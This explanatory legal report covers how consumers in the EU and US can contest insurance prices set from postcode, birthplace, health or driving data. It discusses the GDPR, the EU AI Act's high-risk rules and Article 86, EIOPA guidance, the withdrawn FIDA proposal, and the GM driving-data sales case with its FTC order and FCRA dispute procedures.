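An Italian government bill would reduce how much a driver's postcode affects the price of car insurance. *Riforma RC auto CAP* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved the bill on 23 July 2026 and that it was still before the Chamber of Deputies on 16 November. Insurers want stronger measures against fraud first, because otherwise they would spread the cost of fraud in some areas across all their customers. The bill could help people who live in Naples, but a driver born there who has moved to Milan would gain little, because her postcode is already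 cheap to insure in.

### What a driver can contest

In the invented example, the driver who pays extra for somebody else's accident can have the claims record corrected and ask the insurer to recalculate. To help find the mistake, she can request a statement of her claims. EU motor insurance law requires the insurer to provide it within 15 days and to cover at least the last five years.

Correction doesn't help a woman in Milan who gets a high quote because she was born in Accra, Ghana, since her birthplace is recorded accurately. An objection under Article 21 probably fails too, since insurers usually process such data to prepare a contract. She would have to challenge the rule that raises her price because of her birthplace, and discrimination law is better suited to that. Under Directive 2000/43, once a claimant shows facts that suggest ethnic discrimination, the company must prove there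 was none.

But she has only one quote. If it is for €650, she can't tell whether a woman born in Milan would have been quoted the same or €437. In 2002, Udo Enwereuzor, who has Italian and Nigerian nationality, could find out by phoning an insurer twice and giving a different nationality each time. He told AlgorithmWatch that this no longer works because insurers already have his details on file under his tax code. An Italian tax code contains sex, date of birth and place of birth, so he can't easily leave any of them out.

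A driver could do what the researchers did and enter an invented profile on a comparison site, identical to her own except for the birthplace. A single small price difference would prove little, because the cheapest quote changed by more than €5 in 7% of the researchers' repeated queries. A difference of €213 that persists over several attempts would be much better evidence. She should not buy the policy under the false birthplace, because the insurer could later hold the false information against her. Even a careful test on one site won't show which companies decided not to quote.

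Organisations can pool such evidence. Enwereuzor and Asgi, an association for immigration law, sued the insurer Linear. Linear stopped using nationality after a court in Bologna issued a decree in 2018.

### Is a premium an automated decision?

Article 22 GDPR would give the woman from Accra a right to contest the price itself if setting it counts as an automated decision. Software calculates online quotes without human review, so the dispute is over whether the price affects her as significantly as a legal effect would.

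The data protection authorities' 2018 guidelines can support either answer. Under the guidelines, different prices can have a significant effect if, for example, "prohibitively high" ones effectively bar someone from a product. This suggests that an ordinary surcharge isn't enough. But the guidelines also illustrate the duty to explain automated decisions with an insurer that sets car premiums from driving behaviour, and the premiums in that example don't have to be prohibitive.

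Insurers can reasonably argue that most premiums don't affect customers significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A customer can compare offers and reject the expensive one, and the median surcharge of €57 for a driver born in Ghana is annoying but would seriously affect few people. If every price difference counted as significant, Article 22 would also cover a large part of online shopping.

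However, car insurance is compulsory, so someone who can't afford it can't legally drive and may lose a job that requires a car. Italian insurers may not refuse liability cover, so the most obvious way for one to get rid of an unwanted customer is to quote a very high price. The guidelines count exclusion and discrimination among the most serious effects. In 2021, a court in Amsterdam took a broad view of financial effects when it treated automatic deductions from the pay of drivers for Ola, a ride-hailing company, as automated decisions. But unlike people comparing insurance quotes, those drivers couldn't compare Ola's deduction with eight others before accepting it.

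Whether a price difference qualifies probably depends on its size and on what other cover the driver can get. A €10 difference between Rome and Milan wouldn't qualify. A €1,116 surcharge should qualify unless the driver can easily buy similar cover elsewhere for much less, since the average Italian premium was €422 in the second quarter of 2026.

Even then, the insurer could rely on the contract exception and would owe her only a human review. The reviewer could correct a claims class but would be unlikely to change the company's prices for one customer. She would gain more from the explanation under Article 15, because the insurer would have to tell her whether her birthplace had raised the price. To get it, she may first have to show that the effect on her was significant, which is hard to do without knowing the size of the surcharge.

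## Life and health insurance and the EU AI Act

A life insurer needs much more information about a person than a car insurer does, and most of it is medical. The GDPR has stricter rules for medical data, and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, will add duties for insurers that use AI to assess people.

### An application for life cover

A hypothetical 40-year-old man applies for life insurance that would pay his family €200,000. The form asks about his weight, smoking, medicines, hospital stays and treatment in recent years. Many forms also ask whether another insurer has turned the applicant down, so a mistaken refusal can lead to others.

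An insurer that is concerned about an applicant's answer may write to the applicant's doctor. In Germany, section 213 of the Insurance Contract Act allows this only with the applicant's consent, and only for information the insurer needs to assess the risk. The insurer must tell the applicant before asking the doctor, and the applicant can object.

The price starts from a mortality table, which gives the share of people of each age who die within a year. If S is the sum insured, q the probability from the table and r the surcharge for extra risk, a year's cover costs the insurer on average

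S × q × (1 + r)

If q is 0.1%, the cost without a surcharge is €200,000 × 0.001 = €200, to which the insurer adds its expenses and profit. A 100% surcharge for a heart condition raises the €200 to €400.

But this man has no heart condition. Years ago his doctor wrote "suspected arrhythmia" in the file to justify a test, and the result was normal. The note was accurate at the time, so he has a weaker claim to deletion than the loan applicant with a stranger's debt in her file. He can still have the record completed under Article 16 GDPR. He should also send the test result to the insurer, since a change in the doctor's file doesn't update the insurer's copy.

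Some insurers also reward customers for sharing data from a fitness tracker or an app. Generali's Vitality programme is the best-known example in Germany. Under a clause in one disability policy linked to it, the insurer treated customers as not having lived healthily if it didn't receive their data, which could happen simply because a battery died. The Federal Court of Justice struck the clause down in June 2024 (IV ZR 437/22).

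### How free is consent to medical questions?

Article 9 GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless one of its exceptions applies. An insurer can use a person's income or address if it needs them for a contract, but that need isn't one of the exceptions for health data. The insurer therefore usually needs the applicant's explicit consent or a national law that permits the processing. The same rule applies to step counts and heart rates when an insurer uses them to draw conclusions about health.

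Article 22(4) adds that a company may base an automated decision on health data only with explicit consent or under a law serving a substantial public interest, and only with suitable safeguards, even if the decision is necessary for a contract. If software alone refuses the man because of his supposed arrhythmia, the insurer must satisfy both articles. Many insurers let software accept simple applications and pass the rest to an underwriter, an employee who assesses risks. If the underwriter really makes the decision to refuse, Article 22 doesn't apply to it.

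As with credit scores, consent is hardly free when every insurer asks the same questions and nobody gets a policy without answering them. Under Article 7(4) of the GDPR, the main test is whether a company makes a contract depend on consent to processing that the contract doesn't require. An insurer can reasonably argue that it needs health information to price life insurance. If so, consent protects the applicant very little, and the real protection is the limit on what the insurer may ask. Ireland takes a more candid approach in section 50 of its Data Protection Act 2018, which lets insurers process health data where necessary and proportionate, without relying on the applicant's consent.

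Insurers sold life cover long before fitness trackers existed, so they can hardly argue that tracker data is necessary. They describe sharing it as voluntary because customers only gain a discount, but that discount can raise the price for customers who don't share. Suppose an insurer needs an average of €400 a year from each customer, and half of them share their data and pay €360. The other half then have to pay €440, which is €80 more than those who share.

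### Cancer diagnoses and connected devices

A right to dispute data doesn't help someone whose medical record is correct. Two laws address this by excluding certain information from the assessment.

Under Article 14(4) of the consumer credit directive, insurers may not use a past cancer diagnosis for insurance linked to a loan once a set time has passed since the end of treatment. This insurance is typically a policy that repays the debt if the borrower dies. Each country chooses the period, up to 15 years. If a woman finished treatment in March 2012 and her country has chosen the maximum, insurers can't use her diagnosis after March 2027. She doesn't have to show that she is healthy or that the insurer's statistics are out of date.

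The rule is limited because the European Union directive doesn't apply to mortgages or to most loans above €100,000, for which a borrower is most likely to need life cover. National law can go further. France has set the period at five years since 2022 and includes mortgages. It also bans all medical questions if the insured share of a home loan is at most €200,000 and the borrower will have repaid it before turning 60.

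Belgium's law of 10 December 2020 covers individual life insurance and health insurance. An insurer may not refuse applicants or charge them more because they decline to use a connected device that collects data on their health or lifestyle. It also may not make acceptance, price or cover depend on whether a customer agrees to share such data. This rules out both the €360 and the €440 offers, whether or not consent to the tracker was freely given.

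The objection to both laws is that they stop insurers from taking real differences in risk into account. A cancer survivor may still have a higher risk of dying after 15 years, in which case other customers pay for it, and a Belgian who runs every morning can't get a lower premium for it. Whether cancer survivors should pay for the remaining risk themselves is a political question, which is better settled by a legislature than through complaints to an insurer.

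The woman has to know about the rule, however. If a form asks whether she has ever had cancer and she answers truthfully, the insurer has information it must ignore, and she can't see whether it has done so.

### What the AI Act treats as high-risk

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Point 5(b) of the annex covers AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or establishes their credit score. Point 5(c) covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain how it reads these points:

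| What the AI system does | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| Calculates a score that a credit bureau passes to a lender | Yes |
| Sets interest rates, separately from the credit assessment | No |
| Mainly detects fraud in loan applications | No |
| Assesses risk or sets prices for life, health or long-term care insurance | Yes |
| Does the same for life insurance linked to a loan | Yes |
| Does the same for car or home insurance | No |
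| Checks claims on a health policy | No |
| Handles complaints about a refused loan or policy | No, unless it assesses creditworthiness again |

The AI Act is simpler than the GDPR in one respect. A credit bureau's scoring system is high-risk because of its intended purpose, so nobody has to prove how heavily a particular bank relied on a score.

The exceptions are harder to defend. A tool that looks for forged payslips is exempt from the high-risk rules even if a lender also uses its output to assess creditworthiness. If the tool mistakes an employer's new payslip layout for a forgery, an honest applicant could be refused a loan. Life and health insurance have no such exception, and a fraud tool falls outside the high-risk rules only if it is a separate system.

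The draft also excludes scoring for services it considers non-essential, such as premium credit cards and holiday loans. A system used for both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk, so a bank with one model for all its consumer loans can't use this exception. The bank could use it for a separate model built only for holiday loans, although the applicants and possible mistakes would be much the same.

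Leaving out claims seems the most questionable choice for health insurance, because a patient whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for an operation can lose far more than an applicant who pays a surcharge. The European Commission reasons, correctly, that checking whether a policy covers a treatment is different from assessing a person's risk.

The AI Act's high-risk rules don't cover car insurance because life and health are the only types of insurance listed in Annex III. The rules therefore don't protect the woman from Accra in the previous section, however large her surcharge.

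All this applies only if the software counts as AI. Under recital 12, the Act shouldn't cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Software that applies an underwriter's rule, such as "arrhythmia: add 100%", is therefore probably outside the Act. It may be covered if a model learned the 100% from past deaths, even though the man pays the same €400 either way.

Much of insurance pricing uses statistical models that fall between these examples and that actuaries have used for decades. Hadjistyllis (2026), in *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuarial association, writes that the guidelines will determine whether life and health pricing models fall within the Act. This slightly overstates their influence, because they won't bind the courts, but insurers and supervisors will probably follow them.

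### Data, oversight and notice

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. An insurer that builds and uses its own pricing model is both.

Article 10 requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Data on cancer patients from the 1990s could fail this requirement because treatment has improved since then. The rule applies to the records from which the model learned, not to the mistaken impression in this applicant's file. Article 26 requires the deployer to make sure that the input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative, but the applicant still needs the GDPR to have his own data corrected.

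Developers sometimes need sensitive data to find out whether a model treats a group unfairly. For example, an insurer can't easily test for ethnic discrimination without knowing people's ethnic origin. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the law that amended the Act in July 2026 extends the legal basis for some processing of sensitive data for this purpose.

Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid trusting it automatically, and disregard or reverse its results. The deployer must assign oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training and authority. The GDPR's requirements for a human reviewer are similar, but the overseer under Article 14 works for the insurer, and the applicant has no right to contact the overseer.

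Before first using a system for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, the deployer must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights (Article 27). The assessment must identify who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints. The deployer sends the assessment to the supervisory authority, not to applicants. The authority can then compare an insurer's planned complaint process with what happens in practice.

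Finally, Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them. The man would learn from this notice that AI was involved, but not that a heart condition he doesn't have doubled his premium.

### Article 86, phrase by phrase

A customer who wants to know the reasons behind the price of his insurance can turn to Article 86 of the AI Act. It gives a right to an explanation to any person subject to a decision "taken by the deployer". This is straightforward to apply to an insurer that runs its own system, but harder to apply to credit, because the bureau deploys the scoring system while the bank decides on the loan. The Court of Justice closed this gap for the GDPR in the SCHUFA case by treating the score itself as a decision. A court could read Article 86 the same way, but it would not have to, because the AI Act is a different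 law.

The AI Act's right to an explanation applies only to decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of the system. Unlike Article 22 GDPR, it does not require the decision to be based "solely" on automated processing, so it still applies when an employee is involved. If an underwriter considers the system's proposed surcharge of 100% and agrees with it, the applicant can ask for an explanation that might not have been available under Article 22.

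The output must come "from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III". This excludes car insurance and everything else marked "no" in the table.

The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similarly significant degree, "in a way that they consider to have an adverse impact" on their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because of the words "they consider", applicants don't have to prove discrimination before they get the information that might reveal it. But their opinion doesn't settle whether the effect is significant. A refusal that prevents a family from buying a home should qualify, though an insurer could argue that an extra €200 a year in premiums doesn't.

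If he meets these conditions, the insurer owes him "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The insurer might tell him that the software proposed the surcharge because of a heart condition and that the underwriter accepted it, which would be enough for him to find the mistake. Article 86 doesn't give him a copy of his data, so he should request one under Article 15 GDPR in the same letter.

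Article 86(3) of the AI Act limits the right to an explanation to cases where other EU law doesn't already provide it. Refused borrowers will mostly rely on Article 18(8) of the consumer credit directive, and people refused entirely by software will mostly rely on Article 15(1)(h) GDPR. Article 86 is therefore most useful for life and health insurance applications where an employee had real influence on the decision.

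Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to state his view, demand a review or require the insurer to answer him. Oddly, he could contest the surcharge under Article 22(3) GDPR if software alone had imposed it, but because an underwriter agreed with the software, he is entitled only to an explanation. One defence of this difference is that a human has already considered his case, but that is reasonable only if the underwriter saw the normal test result and not just the word "arrhythmia".

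He can complain to the market surveillance authority under Article 85 if he thinks the insurer has broken the AI Act. But a wrong decision about one person isn't necessarily a breach, and Article 85 doesn't entitle him to a new decision.

### December 2027, with exceptions

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July. The rules for Annex III systems now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. They were postponed mainly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

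The start date of Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from the duties on high-risk systems, and the Act's general start date is still 2 August 2026. An applicant could therefore argue that the right applies from that date. The insurer would answer that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply, which seems the stronger argument. The GDPR or, for a loan, the consumer credit rules would be a safer basis for a challenge by anyone refused in 2026.

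According to the European Commission's draft, Article 111(2) exempts systems that financial institutions already use by December 2027, unless their design changes significantly. An insurer that launches a pricing model in November 2027 can therefore keep using it without complying, as long as the design stays much the same. Retraining the model on new claims data might count as a significant change or as routine maintenance. If it counts as maintenance, the model could stay exempt for many years, and applicants would have no way of knowing that it was.

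The classification guidelines may also change. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The final version is due at the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026).

### EIOPA's opinion on the rest of insurance

The nearest equivalent for car and home insurance is an opinion that EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, addressed to national supervisors on 6 August 2025 (EIOPA, 2025). It covers AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk (AAE, *Consultation on EIOPA's Opinion on AI governance and risk management*, 2025).

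*EIOPA Consults on Its Opinion on Artificial Intelligence Governance and Risk Management* lists the draft opinion's principles for insurers: fair treatment in the customer's best interest, clear responsibilities for staff, sound data governance, proper records and the ability to explain results meaningfully. How much an insurer has to do depends on the risk, so a model that sets premiums for compulsory car insurance for a million drivers should need closer checks than one that sorts incoming post.

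According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA publishes opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), the opinion interprets existing law, including the GDPR and the EU's directives on insurers' finances and on selling insurance. It creates no new rules, so a driver can't sue an insurer for ignoring it. Nor can customers use the AI Act to force an insurer to explain why a birthplace in Ghana or Laos adds €213. But a driver can cite the opinion in a complaint to the national supervisor, which can ask the insurer for that explanation.

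### The Financial Data Access proposal

In June 2023, the European Commission proposed a regulation on Financial Data Access (FIDA). Customers can already let licensed services read their payment accounts. FIDA would have extended this to savings, investments, loans and some insurance.

The FiDA proposal left out creditworthiness data and life and health insurance data, as Eurofi's *Open Finance and FiDA* notes. Under Article 7, the EBA, the EU's banking authority, was also to write guidelines on how companies could use the data they did receive for consumers' credit scores, and EIOPA was to do the same for risk assessment and pricing in life, health and sickness insurance. Without such guidelines, a life insurer might have asked to see an applicant's investments and inferred things about their health or habits.

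These limits will probably never apply. In its work programme for 2027, published on 4 November 2026, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the FIDA proposal. According to Domain Brief's *Die EU-Kommission will den Entwurf zum Zugang zu Finanzdaten zurückziehen* (2026), it decided to do so because Parliament and the member states had held no joint negotiations since June 2025 and no majority among the member states was in sight. The Commission plans to complete the withdrawal within six months, so FIDA is still formally a proposal in December 2026.

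Insurers are pleased that the EU wants to drop FIDA. Jörg Asmussen, head of the German insurers' association, called the interfaces it would require expensive data highways that no customer had asked for, according to IT Finanzmagazin's *EU will bei FIDA den Stecker ziehen* (2026). The German cooperative banks' association had feared that FIDA would open European financial data to large technology companies from outside Europe. Nolan (2026), in *AI's Back Door to Finance*, expects dropping FIDA to favour such companies. He argues that big American companies can get the data through commercial deals, while small European competitors would have needed a legal right to it.

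The loss of FIDA is modest for someone contesting a price or a refusal. FIDA concerned data sharing between companies, and Eurofi's description mentions no right to challenge the conclusions a company draws from the data. More sharing could also have recreated the problem with fitness trackers, because an insurer might draw conclusions about a customer who refuses permission.

Under the GDPR's right to data portability (Article 20), people can still get the data they have provided to a company in a reusable format and have it sent to another company. The European Commission's *Options for finalising trilogue negotiations* (2026), an unofficial paper from April, acknowledges that this right has worked poorly because there is no convenient standard way to transfer the data. Under the paper's timetable, car insurance data would have been in the first group to open up, two years after the law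 took effect.

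## Driving data sold to insurers: the General Motors case

Between 2016 and 2024, General Motors (GM) recorded how millions of Americans drove and sold the records to companies that supply data to insurers. Some drivers learned of this only when their premiums went up. US law gave drivers a detailed procedure for disputing errors in the records, but many objected that GM had never properly asked for permission to sell them, accurate or not.

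### From the brake pedal to the premium

GM's cars come with OnStar, a connected service that can call for help after a crash. Its Smart Driver feature gave drivers feedback on their driving and awarded them badges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, investigated what else the feature did.

According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in January 2026, software in the car started when the driver switched on the ignition. It logged hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour (129 km/h) and seat belt use, each with the time, the place and the car's identification number. When the trip ended, the car sent the log to GM.

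GM agreed to supply such data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis Risk Solutions in August 2019. Both are consumer reporting agencies, the American legal term for companies, such as credit bureaus, that compile reports on people for lenders, insurers and others. The driving reports typically covered six months, and LexisNexis listed every event with its date and time. Insurers used the reports to refuse or cancel policies and to raise premiums. One customer told GM: "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company."

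Plaintiffs allege that Verisk and LexisNexis also calculated driving scores, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Opinion and Order* (2026). One plaintiff, Chad Weaver, says that his insurer looked up his LexisNexis report around 7 December 2023 and told him the same month that insuring his Corvette would cost about $50 a month more. He says he had no accident, claim or speeding ticket that could explain the increase.

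GM made about $20 million nationwide from the sales, according to California officials cited in Insurance Journal's *GM to pay $12.75 Million to Settle California Driver Privacy Probe* (2026). Law360's *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims* gives the number of drivers as nearly 10.3 million, so GM earned roughly $2 per driver. By comparison, Weaver's increase comes to $600 a year.

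Insurers argue that monitoring rewards good drivers with lower premiums, and some of GM's customers may have paid less because of their reports. The FTC doesn't estimate how many premiums rose or fell.

### One button for two features

Most customers signed up at the dealership, on a series of screens. On the first, GM asked them to accept the OnStar terms and its privacy statement. Anyone who tried to decline got a warning that they would lose all services, including the automatic response to a crash. The second screen combined Smart Driver with alerts about things like low tyre pressure and oil changes, and customers could only accept both or decline both. The third summarised the customer's choices, but it listed the alerts and left out Smart Driver.

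A customer who wanted a warning about low tyre pressure therefore had to accept Smart Driver too, and the summary didn't indicate this. GM didn't mention on the consent screens that it would sell the data to consumer reporting agencies. In its 2018 privacy statement, it mentioned insurers only as companies that might receive data if the customer had signed up for their service or authorised them to request it. Even a careful reader would have expected GM to ask again before sharing data with insurers.

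*GM settles with 36 states for selling driver data* (Smalley, 2026) reports further allegations by state attorneys general. They allege that dealership employees earned bonuses for enrolling customers, and that GM wrongly told more than 370,000 customers that they weren't enrolled and so weren't being monitored. GM allegedly later removed these customers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, while data brokers and insurers kept the data it had already sold them. If so, even customers who had read every screen would have had no reason to object, because GM had told them they weren't enrolled.

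### What GM may no longer do

GM settled with the FTC without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from disclosing driving and location data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years, GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares this data, except for purposes such as emergencies and safety recalls.

GM has to ask for consent separately for each unrelated service, and it can't hide the request in a privacy policy. It must tell drivers who will receive the data. It may not make a feature worse for people who refuse, unless the feature technically needs the data. Drivers can also ask for a copy of their data or have GM delete it.

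These rules would have prevented the second screen, but they do much less for people whose data GM has already sold. GM must ask the buyers to delete the data, and it cannot share data with a buyer again until that buyer confirms it received the request. The buyer does not have to confirm that it deleted anything. The order includes no fine or refunds, and it does not require insurers to recalculate premiums.

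Two trade associations, one for data companies and one for insurers, asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban. Both argued that it would harm consumers and competition, and the data companies' association added that it would deprive people of their rights under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The FTC (2026) replied that the ban was appropriate given GM's misrepresentations, and that drivers can still send data directly to their insurer through an app or a device in the car.

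The argument about rights has some merit, because the act's dispute procedure covers reports from consumer reporting agencies, and an insurer that collects driving data itself doesn't need such a report. But a driver who installs an insurer's app at least knows that the insurer is collecting the data.

### Settlements and lawsuits

The FTC obtained no money from GM, but on 29 October 2026 the company agreed to pay $220 million to settle with 35 states and the District of Columbia, according to Claims Journal's *GM Paying $220 Million to Settle Allegations It Violated Driver Privacy* (2026). That is about eleven times what GM reportedly earned from selling the data. GM must also limit the driving data it collects and get consent before collecting or sharing it.

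California had reached its own $12.75 million settlement in May. Bloomberg Law's *General Motors to Pay $12 Million to End Driver Data Probe* (2026) describes it as the largest fine under the state's privacy law, though it still needed court approval at the time.

Tech Newsday's *California AG says GM sold driver behaviour data without consent* explains that the sales don't seem to have raised premiums directly in California, because state law bars insurers from setting rates with driving behaviour data. The state says GM still violated Californians' privacy. Belgium's law on health trackers similarly limits how insurers can use data, and neither law depends on customers reading a consent screen.

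Texas sued GM in 2024, and Smalley reports that the case is still going. The state wants a jury trial and up to $10,000 for each violation.

Drivers have also sued GM, LexisNexis and Verisk in a federal court in Georgia. Law360's *IN RE* puts the proposed class at 16 million drivers. On 22 April 2026, the judge let most of the claims go ahead, including claims under federal wiretapping law, according to Bloomberg Law's *GM, Analytics Firms Fail to Shake Lawsuit Over Drivers’ Data* (2026). He dismissed a claim under the federal anti-hacking statute because higher premiums aren't the kind of loss it covers. At this stage, a US court assumes the allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation, so the drivers still have to prove their case.

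A similar lawsuit concerns Arity, a company that got driving data from phone apps. The National Law Review reports that wiretapping claims survived there too.

### Disputing a report in the United States

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 covers both credit reports and the driving reports that insurers use. If an insurer refuses or cancels a policy or charges more, even partly because of such a report, it must send the customer an adverse action notice. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and explains the customer's rights.

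The US Supreme Court held in 2007, in *Safeco v. Burr*, that for a new customer "more" means more than the insurer would have charged without considering the report. In the invented example, the driver pays extra for somebody else's accident. If this happened in the United States and the insurer got the false accident from a reporting agency, it would have to tell her that the report had raised her price, though not by how much.

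She then has 60 days to ask the agency for a free copy of the report. If she disputes an entry, the agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, or 45 if she sends more information in the meantime. The agency passes the dispute to the company that supplied the data, which must also investigate. If an entry is found to be wrong or incomplete, or can't be verified, the agency must correct or delete it. If the dispute fails, she can add a short statement to her file.

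This procedure is more precise than rectification under the GDPR, particularly for an entry that nobody can verify. If the phone company can't show that the loan applicant ever owed it €640, the bureau has to remove the debt. After a correction, the agency must, on request, notify insurers that received the report in the past six months. But like the GDPR, the federal act doesn't oblige insurers to recalculate the price. Many states do require them to recalculate it when a credit report turns out to be wrong.

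People can sue an agency or data supplier that investigates a dispute unreasonably, according to The Brief's *FCRA Changes on the Horizon* (2024). They can also sue over careless procedures for preparing reports. For a wilful violation, a court can award each person between $100 and $1,000 without proof of the amount lost, so an award to a class of a million people would total at least $100 million.

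### What makes a driving report inaccurate

An agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure "maximum possible accuracy". LexisNexis and Verisk objected that 42 of the 47 named plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific error in their driving data. The judge counted nine plaintiffs who had described errors of some kind in their reports, including wrong addresses and someone else's social security number. One woman's report showed several instances of hard braking and acceleration on trips of less than five minutes.

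Twenty-eight plaintiffs said that their reports included other people's driving. If a father lends his car to his daughter and she brakes hard six times, the sensors record the braking correctly, but the report attributes it to him. The companies replied that insurers assess the vehicle or the household, not the individual. The judge wasn't persuaded at this stage, because the reports named individual plaintiffs and would stay linked to them even after the other driver had moved out.

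All the plaintiffs also complained about missing context. A driver who brakes hard to avoid hitting a child has driven well, but the report shows only the braking. The companies cited an earlier case in which a court held that a credit report need not explain why someone fell behind on a debt. The judge thought this a poor comparison because a person has either paid a debt or not, whereas companies define bad driving in different ways, and a report can record speeding by someone who kept to the limit. In his view, agencies don't have to ask drivers for their side of the story, but they must make sure that insurers understand what the entries mean.

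This is a generous reading of "inaccurate", and LexisNexis and Verisk may still show that insurers understood the reports. But the judge's distinction is sensible, because "hard braking" sounds like a judgement about the driver, and an insurer can't assess it without knowing the threshold.

The judge also required fairly little proof. Drivers have to make it plausible that wrong information was a substantial factor in a higher premium, but they don't have to rule out every other reason, such as their age or nationwide trends. Weaver met this standard for now because his insurer looked up his report and raised his premium in the same month. Germany's Federal Court of Justice used similar reasoning in the SCHUFA cases six months later.

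### Accurate data and secret formulas

Suppose a nurse drives home after late shifts and often brakes hard at the same badly designed junction. GM's sensors record this correctly, and LexisNexis adds it to her report. If she disputes the entries, LexisNexis asks GM, which confirms them, and they stay. Her reason for accepting Smart Driver, which was to get tyre alerts, does not affect the dispute.

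The act lets agencies supply reports to insurers for underwriting without the customer's consent. The plaintiffs in Georgia argued that LexisNexis and Verisk had supplied reports for an impermissible purpose, but the judge didn't consider the argument because they hadn't pleaded it properly. Drivers like the nurse have to rely on other laws, such as those on wiretapping or deceptive business practices, which don't give them a form to fill in or an answer within 30 days.

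Drivers also can't obtain the scoring formula. An agency must show people what is in their file, but the act exempts risk scores from this duty. The separate right to a credit score and its key factors doesn't cover how those factors are weighted. For instance, an insurer might charge 20% more for a driving score below 60. The nurse's score is 52, and she gets five entries deleted because her husband was driving. Her score rises to 57, so she still pays 20% more. Without the formula, she couldn't have known beforehand whether disputing the entries would lower her premium.

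Borrowers who are refused credit are better protected under another US law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which entitles them to the specific main reasons for the refusal. In the United States, the man in Berlin whose bank wouldn't explain why it had refused him a credit card could have claimed these reasons without arguing about whether software had made the decision.

### How often disputes work

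The best evidence on errors is old and covers credit reports, not driving reports. For a study published in 2013, the FTC had 1,001 people review their reports from the three big national bureaus with an expert's help. Of these, 262 (26%) found and disputed at least one error that might matter to their credit score. A bureau changed at least one report for 206 people (21% of all participants). The score changed for 129 people (13%), and 52 (5.2%) moved into a better risk class, which could get them a cheaper car loan.

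About four in five people who filed a dispute got something changed, but only one in five ended up in a better class. As in the invented loan example, an error mainly matters to people near a cut-off. If the 5.2% rate held for 200 million adults, more than ten million would be in the wrong class because of an error they could have had removed.

The participants had help finding the errors, so disputes may work less well for people who file them alone. A dispute can also lead to a change without fully correcting the report. In an FTC follow-up published in 2015, about 70% of 121 participants with unresolved disputes still believed that at least one disputed item was wrong, though they may not all have been right.

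Complaints have since become very common. In 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau received more than three million complaints about financial companies, and over four-fifths were about credit or consumer reports. This suggests that the dispute procedure leaves many people dissatisfied. It doesn't show that reports have become less accurate, because people can complain repeatedly and some pay credit repair companies to complain for them.

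Driving data are probably harder to dispute than debts, because people can prove that they paid a bill but can rarely prove that they didn't brake hard on a particular day months earlier.

### The same data in the European Union

A carmaker in the EU couldn't lawfully rely on GM's second screen. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, so one button can't cover both tyre alerts and the sale of driving data. Companies may also use data only for the purposes they collected it for, or compatible ones, and pricing someone's insurance is hardly compatible with helping them drive better. Under the EU's rules on electronic communications, a company also generally needs consent to read data from a connected device, unless a service the user has requested strictly requires it. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, applied this rule to cars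 in guidelines in 2021.

The guidelines also cover insurance priced by driving behaviour. They recommend that insurers receive only a score, not the raw record of each trip, and that customers be able to choose an ordinary policy instead. Sending only a score is better for privacy, but it makes mistakes harder to spot unless the customer can still see the trip records used to calculate it.

The nurse would be in a stronger position in the EU because she could have her data erased if it was processed unlawfully, even if every entry was correct, and the carmaker would generally have to tell the recipients about the erasure. But she would first have to find out about the sale. An insurer that gets her data from someone else must inform her, but it can do so in a privacy notice that she may never read. EU law has no general equivalent of the American notice for insurance, so nobody has to notify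 her that a report raised her premium. The new consumer credit rules require something similar, but only after a lender refuses a loan.

Since 12 September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also given people who own, rent or lease a connected product a right to the data it generates. A driver can get her car's data free of charge, or have the manufacturer send it to a company of her choice, such as an insurer. The insurer may use the data only for the purposes she has agreed to. It may not use the data to profile her unless the service she asked for requires it, and it needs a contract with her before passing the data on. Under GM's arrangement, GM chose the buyers, and most drivers didn't know their data was being sold.

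The Data Act can also help a driver dispute an insurer's data. Suppose her insurer's phone app records hard braking while she is on a bus. She could use the car's own data to show that it was parked at home at the time.

The right covers raw and lightly processed data but not conclusions that a company has drawn from them, so she can use it to get the braking events from the manufacturer but needs the GDPR's right of access to get a driving score. If other people also drive the car, the manufacturer may send their data to an insurer at the owner's request only if the GDPR provides a legal basis, such as the other driver's consent. A father who wants to prove that his daughter did the braking may therefore have to ask her first.

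## Changing the rule on automated decisions: the EU proposal and the UK law

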